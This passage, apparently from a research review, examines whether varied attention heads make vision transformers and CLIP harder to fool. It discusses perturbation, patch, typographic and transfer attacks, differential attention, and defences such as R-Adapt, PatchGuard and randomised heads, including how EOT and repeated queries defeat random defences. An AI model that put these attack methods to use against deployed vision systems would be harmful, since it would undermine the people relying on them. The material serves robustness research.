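Nie and colleagues used this observation to build a defence called R-Adapt, which filters out the image's high frequencies and adds a fixed output to the first attention block. In one version, the fixed output comes from running FARE on a white image. It completely replaces the output of standard CLIP's first-layer heads, so those heads have no influence on the result. Across 16 datasets, this version averages 64.5 percent accuracy on clean images and 55.6 percent under attack, compared with 56.2 and 52.8 percent for FARE itself.

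The two parts of the defence overlap, so Shapley values are useful for dividing the accuracy gain between them. On Caltech256, accuracy under attack is 0.0 percent with neither part, 57.5 percent with the filter alone, 44.2 percent with the fixed output alone and 82.5 percent with both. The filter's Shapley value is the average of what it adds alone and what it adds to the fixed output, or (57.5 + 38.3) / 2 = 47.9 points. The fixed output's value is (44.2 + 25.0) / 2 = 34.6 points.

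The exact robustness figures may be too favourable. For the version of R-Adapt that doesn't need a robust model, the standard projected gradient descent attack lowered average accuracy to 39.2 percent with perturbations limited to 4/255. An improved version of the attack, which is normally stronger, lowered it only to 48.4 percent, so it evidently missed many perturbations that would have worked. This doesn't undermine the differences between heads, but the worst-case accuracy may be lower than reported.

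FARE's most helpful first-layer heads favour the same kind of region. These could be called "visually robust regions" because they are hard to attack, but they are mostly blank, so an attacker would gain little from aiming at them. Standard CLIP is closer to the usual surrogates, and its first-layer attention follows the outlines and textures of objects.

### Following a perturbation through the network

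Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, measured where a perturbation's effects appear in ViT-B. They made 500 pairs of clean and perturbed images. They designed each perturbation to make the final CLS vector resemble that of an image from another class, then compared the clean and perturbed vectors in every layer.

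In layers 1 to 3, the CLS vectors of the two images were very similar. They diverged gradually in layers 4 to 9 and sharply in layers 10 to 12, where the perturbed image's vector moved towards the other class. The patch tokens followed the same pattern. The clearest divergence in the middle layers was in the outputs of the feed-forward networks, and in the late layers it was in the outputs of the attention blocks.

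Islam and colleagues also estimated the importance of individual neurons by multiplying each neuron's activity by its gradient. They then counted the neurons that were among the most important for the perturbed image but not for the clean one. Among the top 2 percent of neurons, the share of these new ones peaked at 60 to 70 percent in the late layers, then fell sharply in the final layer. The change appeared earlier and more strongly in the feed-forward networks than in the attention blocks.

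This can be consistent with Nie and colleagues' finding that robustness comes mainly from the first layers, although the two seem to conflict. A small early difference can grow as it passes through the network, so an early layer that removes it prevents larger differences later. Large differences in a late layer don't show that the layer caused the error, because it may only be responding to corrupted input.

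The measurements also don't distinguish between heads. Islam and colleagues compared each attention block's output after the output matrix, where the contributions of all 12 heads have been added together. A large change in two heads could therefore produce the same measurement as a small change in all 12.

A head-by-head version of this experiment would test Liu and colleagues' suggestion. A researcher could run a transferable perturbation through ViT-B/16, replace one head's output with its output on the clean image, and record how much of the correct label's score returns. Repeating this for all 144 heads would show whether the damage is concentrated in a few of them. If the perturbation doesn't rely on specific heads, no single replacement should restore much of the score. The researcher would also have to replace groups of heads, because if two heads carry the same damage, replacing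 only one could restore little. None of the studies described here does this for perturbations that transfer between models.

### Heads that respond to written words

CLIP learns from captioned images to read text as well as recognise objects, and typographic attacks exploit this. For example, putting a label with the word "piano" on an apple might make CLIP classify the apple as a piano. The attacker doesn't need gradients or access to the network.

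Researchers have looked for the source of this weakness at different levels. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) uses small additional networks to break down the vectors passed between CLIP's layers into separate features. These vectors already contain the summed outputs of all heads, so the method doesn't directly show which head supplied a feature. *Dyslexify* (2025) instead locates the components that make the model respond to text and suppresses them while the model runs, without gradients or further training.

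*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) breaks each head's activity into features and scores the head by how much information about text it carries, without using labelled images. When CLIP classifies an image, the method shifts the selected heads' attention away from the patch tokens, so that they collect less from the part of the image that shows the word.

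Across five versions of CLIP and four typographic benchmarks, suppressing the selected heads improved object classification under attack by 46.9 percent in the best case and lowered accuracy in general image recognition by at most 1 percent. The small loss suggests that these heads matter less than others for recognising objects, although other heads may simply have taken over their work.

Typographic attacks are thus the clearest example of an attack that works through particular heads. This doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues, because reading is a specialised skill and a written word works only if the network can read it, whereas a small perturbation doesn't depend on that skill. If a defender suppresses some heads, the word on the label stays the same, but an attacker with access to the changed network can compute a new perturbation that works through the remaining heads.

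## Does making heads differ make a model harder to attack?

There is no good evidence that more varied heads make a vision transformer harder to attack. Differential attention, which subtracts one attention map from another, makes heads less alike in a language model, but small vision transformers that use it are often easier to fool. An anomaly detector became more robust when its training spread attention more evenly, which would tend to make heads more alike. None of these experiments changed head diversity alone, so they can't isolate its effect. Most also used white-box attacks, so they are weak evidence about perturbations transferred from another model.

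### When variety could help

If two heads depend on the same region, damage to that region affects both. Whether using different regions is safer depends on what the attacker is allowed to change. Suppose the score for the correct label is a weighted sum of two numbers, one per region, and each head supplies half of the total weight. The table shows how much of the score a white-box attacker can remove.

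| Limit on the attacker | Both heads use region 1 | Each head uses its own region |
|---|---|---|
| Each number may change by at most ε | ε | ε |
| The total change, measured as a distance, is at most ε | ε | 0.71ε |
| The attacker may erase one region | All of it | Half of it |

Under the usual limit on each pixel value, the attacker can change both regions at full strength, so variety gives no protection.

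In a transfer attack, the attacker doesn't know which regions the victim uses. If the surrogate depends only on region 1, its perturbation removes ε from the victim whose heads both use region 1, but only half as much from the victim with varied heads. If the surrogate depends only on region 2, the victim with identical heads loses nothing. Variety therefore helps when surrogates and victims tend to favour the same region, which is the assumption behind the shared-region explanation. Real networks aren't weighted sums, but the example shows why white-box results aren't enough to determine whether variety helps against transfer attacks.

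### Subtracting one attention map from another

Ye and colleagues proposed differential attention for language models. Each head computes two attention maps, A₁ and A₂, from separate queries and keys, and applies their difference to a single set of values:

$$\text{DA} = (A_1 - \lambda A_2)\,V$$

The number λ is usually learned, with a default starting value of 0.8. The subtraction is meant to cancel attention that both maps give to irrelevant tokens.

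In the earlier five-token example, head A had the weights (0.28, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04, 0.6) and head C had (0.04, 0.04, 0.04, 0.28, 0.6). If these were the two maps of one differential head, with λ = 0.8, that head's weights would be (0.248, 0.008, 0.008, −0.184, 0.12). The weight on the shared sink would fall from 0.6 to 0.12, and the fourth patch would get a negative weight, which softmax alone can't produce.

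Kong and colleagues trained a 0.4-billion-parameter differential language model and compared its heads with those of an ordinary transformer. The differential heads had less similar attention maps and outputs, as measured by cosine distance and CKA. Kong and colleagues also tested an ordinary model with half as many heads, each twice as wide, because differential models usually have this layout. Its heads were no less redundant than those of the first ordinary model, so the smaller number of heads doesn't explain the difference. Importance was also spread more evenly across the differential heads.

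Some of the drop in map similarity could follow directly from the subtraction. Suppose a second head uses the same two maps but subtracts A from C instead. The two heads' final maps then have a cosine of −0.70, compared with 0.87 for A and C. The lower CKA is better evidence that the heads pass on different information. But Kong and colleagues studied a language model and didn't attack it.

### Differential attention under attack

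Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, tested the idea on images. They began with how strongly the combined map responds to a small change in the input. If θ is the angle between the gradients of the two maps, then

$$\lVert\nabla A_{\text{DA}}\rVert^2 = \lVert\nabla A_1\rVert^2 + \lambda^2\lVert\nabla A_2\rVert^2 - 2\lambda\lVert\nabla A_1\rVert\,\lVert\nabla A_2\rVert\cos\theta$$

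With λ = 0.8 and gradients of equal length, the combined map is 0.2 times as sensitive as A₁ if the gradients point the same way, 1.28 times if they are at right angles and 1.8 times if they point in opposite directions. Subtraction reduces sensitivity only when the cosine of the angle between them is above 0.4. It therefore cancels much of a perturbation's effect when the two maps respond to it alike, but can amplify the effect when they respond differently.

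This is nearly the opposite of the idea that variety protects a model, but it applies to the two maps inside a differential head. An ordinary layer adds its heads' outputs, which reverses the sign of the last term, so opposed responses in different heads would partly cancel.

Takahashi and colleagues trained ordinary and differential vision transformers (DiffViTs) from scratch on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of 32 by 32 pixel images. The single-layer DiffViT was easier to fool than the ordinary single-layer transformer in every comparison, with both small perturbations and patches. They also trained four-layer versions on Tiny ImageNet. The table gives attack success rates in percent, counting an attack as successful if it changes the model's own prediction.

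| Attack | DiffViT | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation up to 0.5/255 | 23.6 | 18.7 |
| Perturbation up to 1/255 | 28.2 | 23.1 |
| Perturbation up to 2/255 | 38.7 | 38.6 |
| Perturbation up to 4/255 | 63.2 | 64.9 |
| 2 by 2 patch | 18.3 | 15.0 |
| 4 by 4 patch | 45.6 | 40.7 |
| 8 by 8 patch | 64.7 | 61.4 |

DiffViT is about five points more vulnerable to the smallest perturbations, but the difference disappears as the limit rises.

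The strength of the subtraction had a larger effect. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 1/255, attack success rose from 40.7 percent with a starting λ of 0.5 to 85.0 percent at 0.8, then fell to 41.6 percent at 0.95. The formula explains the rise if the gradients are opposed, but it doesn't explain the fall. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that the model subtracts too much at 0.95. Training can also change λ and both maps, so the starting value alone doesn't determine the final sensitivity.

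With perturbations limited to 1/255, attacks succeeded less often on DiffViTs with more layers, and the deeper ones became more robust than ordinary ViTs. At 4/255, attacks on both usually succeeded. Takahashi and colleagues attribute the crossover at 1/255 to noise cancellation that builds up over layers. In their theory, each differential layer multiplies the limit on a perturbation's size by one constant, and each ordinary layer multiplies it by another. But the network with the smaller constant would then have the lower limit at every depth, so the theory as written doesn't produce a crossover.

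They also compared CLIP with DiffCLIP, a version that uses differential attention, both at ViT-B/16 size. DiffCLIP was consistently more vulnerable on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, but the differences on ImageNet were small. Both models have 12 layers, so extra depth evidently doesn't always remove the weakness.

These experiments are closer to the question than the language model study, but they didn't measure how similar the heads were. Differential attention may not have made DiffViT's heads less alike. Even if it did, the subtraction alone could have caused the vulnerability. All the attacks had access to the model under attack, so the results also don't show whether DiffViT resists perturbations made using another network.

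### Changing the number of heads

Wang and Ruan (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers via Cauchy Problem*, compared small ViTs with one and four heads per layer. They used 128-dimensional token vectors throughout and trained every model from scratch on CIFAR-10. The table shows percent accuracy on clean images and under two white-box attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes 20 gradient steps within a fixed limit on the change to the image. The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) searches for the smallest change that alters the label.

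| Layers | Heads per layer | Clean | PGD | CW | Average stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 81.9 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 82.0 | 40.7 | 3.9 | 18.2 |
| 8 | 1 | 83.6 | 44.2 | 4.0 | 7.2 |
| 8 | 4 | 83.4 | 46.3 | 4.8 | 10.0 |

Four heads did slightly better than one under both attacks. Variety among the heads could explain this, since a single head has none, but each of the four heads was also only a quarter as wide. Wang and Ruan didn't measure whether the four heads differed. The gains are at most 2.1 points, with only one result per model, so normal variation between training runs could also account for them.

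The last column comes from their theory, which treats the layers of a network as steps in solving a differential equation. The Cauchy problem asks how such an equation develops from a given starting point, here the image. If J(t) describes how the block at depth t responds to small changes in its input, a perturbation of size ε grows to at most about

$$\lVert\Delta x(T)\rVert \le \varepsilon\,\exp\!\left(\int_{t_0}^{T}\lVert J(t)\rVert\,dt\right)$$

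The norm of J is the largest factor by which a block can enlarge a small change, and the "stretch" is the average of this norm over layers. The norm was highest in the first and last layers.

Using four heads increased both the stretch and the accuracy under attack, even though a lower stretch should make a model more robust. Wang and Ruan point out that the stretch varied much more in the ViTs than in similar convolutional models. The formula also gives only an upper limit, so a model with a higher limit can still be harder to fool.

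### Removing attention altogether

Wang and Ruan also replaced attention with convolution to test whether attention itself makes a model robust. The table averages their results for two attention models and four convolutional models of medium size, leaving out those with 32 by 32 patches.

| Model type | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 rounds | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 86.9 | 41.5 | 26.4 | 5.1 |
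| Convolution | 87.7 | 34.2 | 19.6 | 7.6 |

They conclude that attention helps against weak attacks and hurts against strong ones. The evidence that it hurts against strong attacks is less clear. Their abstract calls PGD a strong attack, but in their main experiments they treat the seven-round version as weak and CW as strong. Convolution does only 2.5 points better under CW, where nearly every attack succeeds. CW also differs from the other attacks in more than strength, because it searches for a small total change instead of using a fixed limit. In the smaller models, however, convolution also did better under 20 rounds of PGD, with 49.2 percent accuracy compared with 40.7 percent for four-head attention in four layers.

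*Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers* (2022) concludes, by contrast, that attention contributes to robustness, and attributes this to tokens forming natural clusters. It introduces networks that use attention to process channels as well as to mix tokens, and reports that they are much more robust than comparable ViTs and convolutional networks. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) notes, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues did, that heads in the lower layers vary in how far they attend. It suggests that ViTs may do well on three robustness benchmarks partly because attention can learn context. Neither paper shows that differences between heads cause the robustness.

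### Spreading attention over more tokens

Widening each head's attention doesn't necessarily make the heads attend to different places. *PatchGuard* (Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of wider attention in an anomaly detector, which looks for defects or disease in images and marks where they are. It measures width by "attention degree", the average number of input tokens that each output token attends to.

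A set of brain scans was first divided into five groups by attention degree. Attacks did less damage in groups with a higher degree, for both a normally trained detector and an adversarially trained one. This correlation doesn't establish that wider attention protects the detector, because scans that produce wider attention may also be easier to classify for other reasons.

Their training method provides a better test. It adds a penalty to the detector's loss that pushes the last layer towards wider attention:

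$$R(x) = \frac{1}{\sum_{i,j,k} A_{ijk}\,\mathbb{1}(A_{ijk}\le\delta)}$$

Here A_ijk is the weight that head i gives to input patch k for output patch j. The threshold δ is one divided by the number of patches, which is the weight each patch would get if attention were spread evenly. The penalty falls as more attention goes to patches with weights at or below δ.

The formula measures how widely attention is spread, not how much the heads differ. In the original four-patch example, head A has the weights (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and head C has (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7). A layer with these two heads gets the same penalty as a layer with two copies of A. The penalty is lowest when every head spreads its attention evenly over all the patches, which makes their maps identical.

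The table shows how the penalty's weight affects AUROC, averaged over four industrial and medical datasets. AUROC is the percent chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen anomaly above a randomly chosen normal example. The attacks ran for 1,000 rounds with a limit of 8/255, and all versions of the detector were adversarially trained.

| Weight of the penalty | Finding abnormal images, clean | Under attack | Locating abnormal areas, clean | Under attack |
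|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.8 | 67.5 | 95.4 | 70.1 |
| 1 | 89.1 | 77.1 | 95.1 | 81.6 |
| 2 | 87.8 | 77.5 | 93.4 | 80.4 |
| 5 | 78.8 | 68.1 | 84.0 | 72.4 |

A moderate penalty raised scores under attack by about 10 points with little loss on clean images. Nafez and colleagues tried several other attacks, including AutoAttack, which combines different methods. The scores stayed close to those in the main test, so the gain doesn't seem to come from a weakness in one attack.

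The experiment changes only the penalty, so it is good evidence that the penalty improves robustness in this task. But Nafez and colleagues didn't report how similar the heads were with and without it. If the penalty worked as intended, the heads probably became more alike while the detector became more robust. That would be evidence against the idea that robustness requires varied heads. Image classifiers might behave differently, because a detector evaluates each patch separately.

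Nafez and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why narrow attention should be vulnerable, but it is not convincing. They derive an upper limit on the input perturbation needed to produce a given change in a layer's output. The limit includes the largest eigenvalue of the attention map's pseudo-inverse, a substitute for an inverse when a matrix has none. This eigenvalue is 1 if every token attends only to itself, and they expect it to be larger when attention is wider. But it is also 1 if attention is spread evenly over all tokens, because that map is its own pseudo-inverse. An upper limit on the perturbation also doesn't show that an attacker needs a large one.

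*Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers* (2023) addresses a similar problem, which it calls token overfocusing, where attention concentrates on a few tokens. It combines a new way of pooling tokens with a loss that diversifies attention across tokens, which is again different from diversifying it across heads.

*Towards Robust Vision Transformer* (2021) multiplies the attention score for each query and key by a learned factor that depends only on the two tokens' positions in the image. These factors don't explicitly make heads differ. The final model also uses several other components that improve robustness and a new form of data augmentation, so its overall robustness can't be attributed to the attention change alone.

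### Diversity as a by-product of robust training

Croce and Hein's adversarially trained DeiT-S had more varied head maps than the ordinary version, but this doesn't show that the variety protects it. Adversarial training changes all of a network's weights, so varied maps could be a result of robustness instead of a cause. In Nafez and colleagues' detector, adversarial training was also accompanied by wider attention. Robust CLIP shows a different pattern, in which the first attention block passes on nearly the same information for every image. Robust networks therefore don't seem to share one arrangement of heads.

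Chen and colleagues' penalty on similar attention maps would be a more direct tool. A researcher could train the same classifier with different strengths of this penalty, check how much the heads' maps differ, and attack the versions with similar clean accuracy. The researcher would also need to check how widely each head spreads its attention, because the PatchGuard experiment suggests that this alone can affect robustness.

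### White-box attacks and transferred perturbations

*Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021) compared seven vision transformers with three convolutional networks on 1,000 ImageNet images that every model classified correctly. Some of the transformers were plain ViTs, and others added modules that capture local detail. The ranking depended on the white-box attack. The eight-layer ViT-S/16 was the hardest to fool when PGD could change each pixel value by at most 1/255, but the transformers with added modules did best when the limit was on the total distance between the original and altered images. The 24-layer ViT-L/16 did best under CW with a distance measure.

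A single robustness score would therefore be a poor way to judge whether varied heads help. The models also differ in depth, size and training data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of their heads.

Perturbations transferred within an architecture family, but less well between large and small versions. Perturbations made on vision transformers also fooled convolutional networks, but transfer in the other direction was poor. The transformers were also harder to fool directly in many of the tests, so a relatively robust model can still be useful to an attacker as a surrogate.

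Head diversity would need separate tests for these two roles. One would use the model with varied heads as the victim and measure whether perturbations made on other networks fool it less often. The other would use it as the surrogate and measure whether its perturbations fool other networks less often, as we would expect from Liu and colleagues' explanation.

### Randomising heads as a defence

A defender could also drop or permute heads at random each time the model classifies an image. An attacker who ignores this would compute a perturbation for one version of the model and then face another. To test the defence fairly, the attacker has to be allowed to adapt to it. Expectation over transformation (EOT) does this by averaging the gradient over M random versions of the model:

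$$g = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\nabla_x J\big(f_{r_m}(x),\,y\big)$$

Here r_m is one random choice, such as an order of the heads. The average favours changes that work for many choices.

None of the robustness studies discussed here tests random heads with EOT. Aldahdooh and colleagues used EOT against defences that process the image before classification, for example by compressing it or by cropping and rescaling it. They warn that an attacker can easily get around such defences with adaptive methods. Under EOT, transformers with added local modules were more robust than plain ViTs and ResNets, but this is not evidence about randomising heads.

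Liu and colleagues' attack draws a new permutation of the heads in each round, which is much like using EOT with one random version per round. It is therefore already close to an adaptive attack on a model that permutes its heads. The finished perturbation should be less sensitive to head order, so a model that shuffles its heads might gain little protection from doing so.

Random dropping would probably reduce accuracy only slightly, since Liu and colleagues' ViT lost little accuracy when heads were removed. But if the remaining heads can preserve a correct answer, they may also preserve a wrong one caused by the perturbation. An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly is also more likely to succeed. A perturbation that works for 60 percent of the random choices of heads to drop has a 94 percent chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts.
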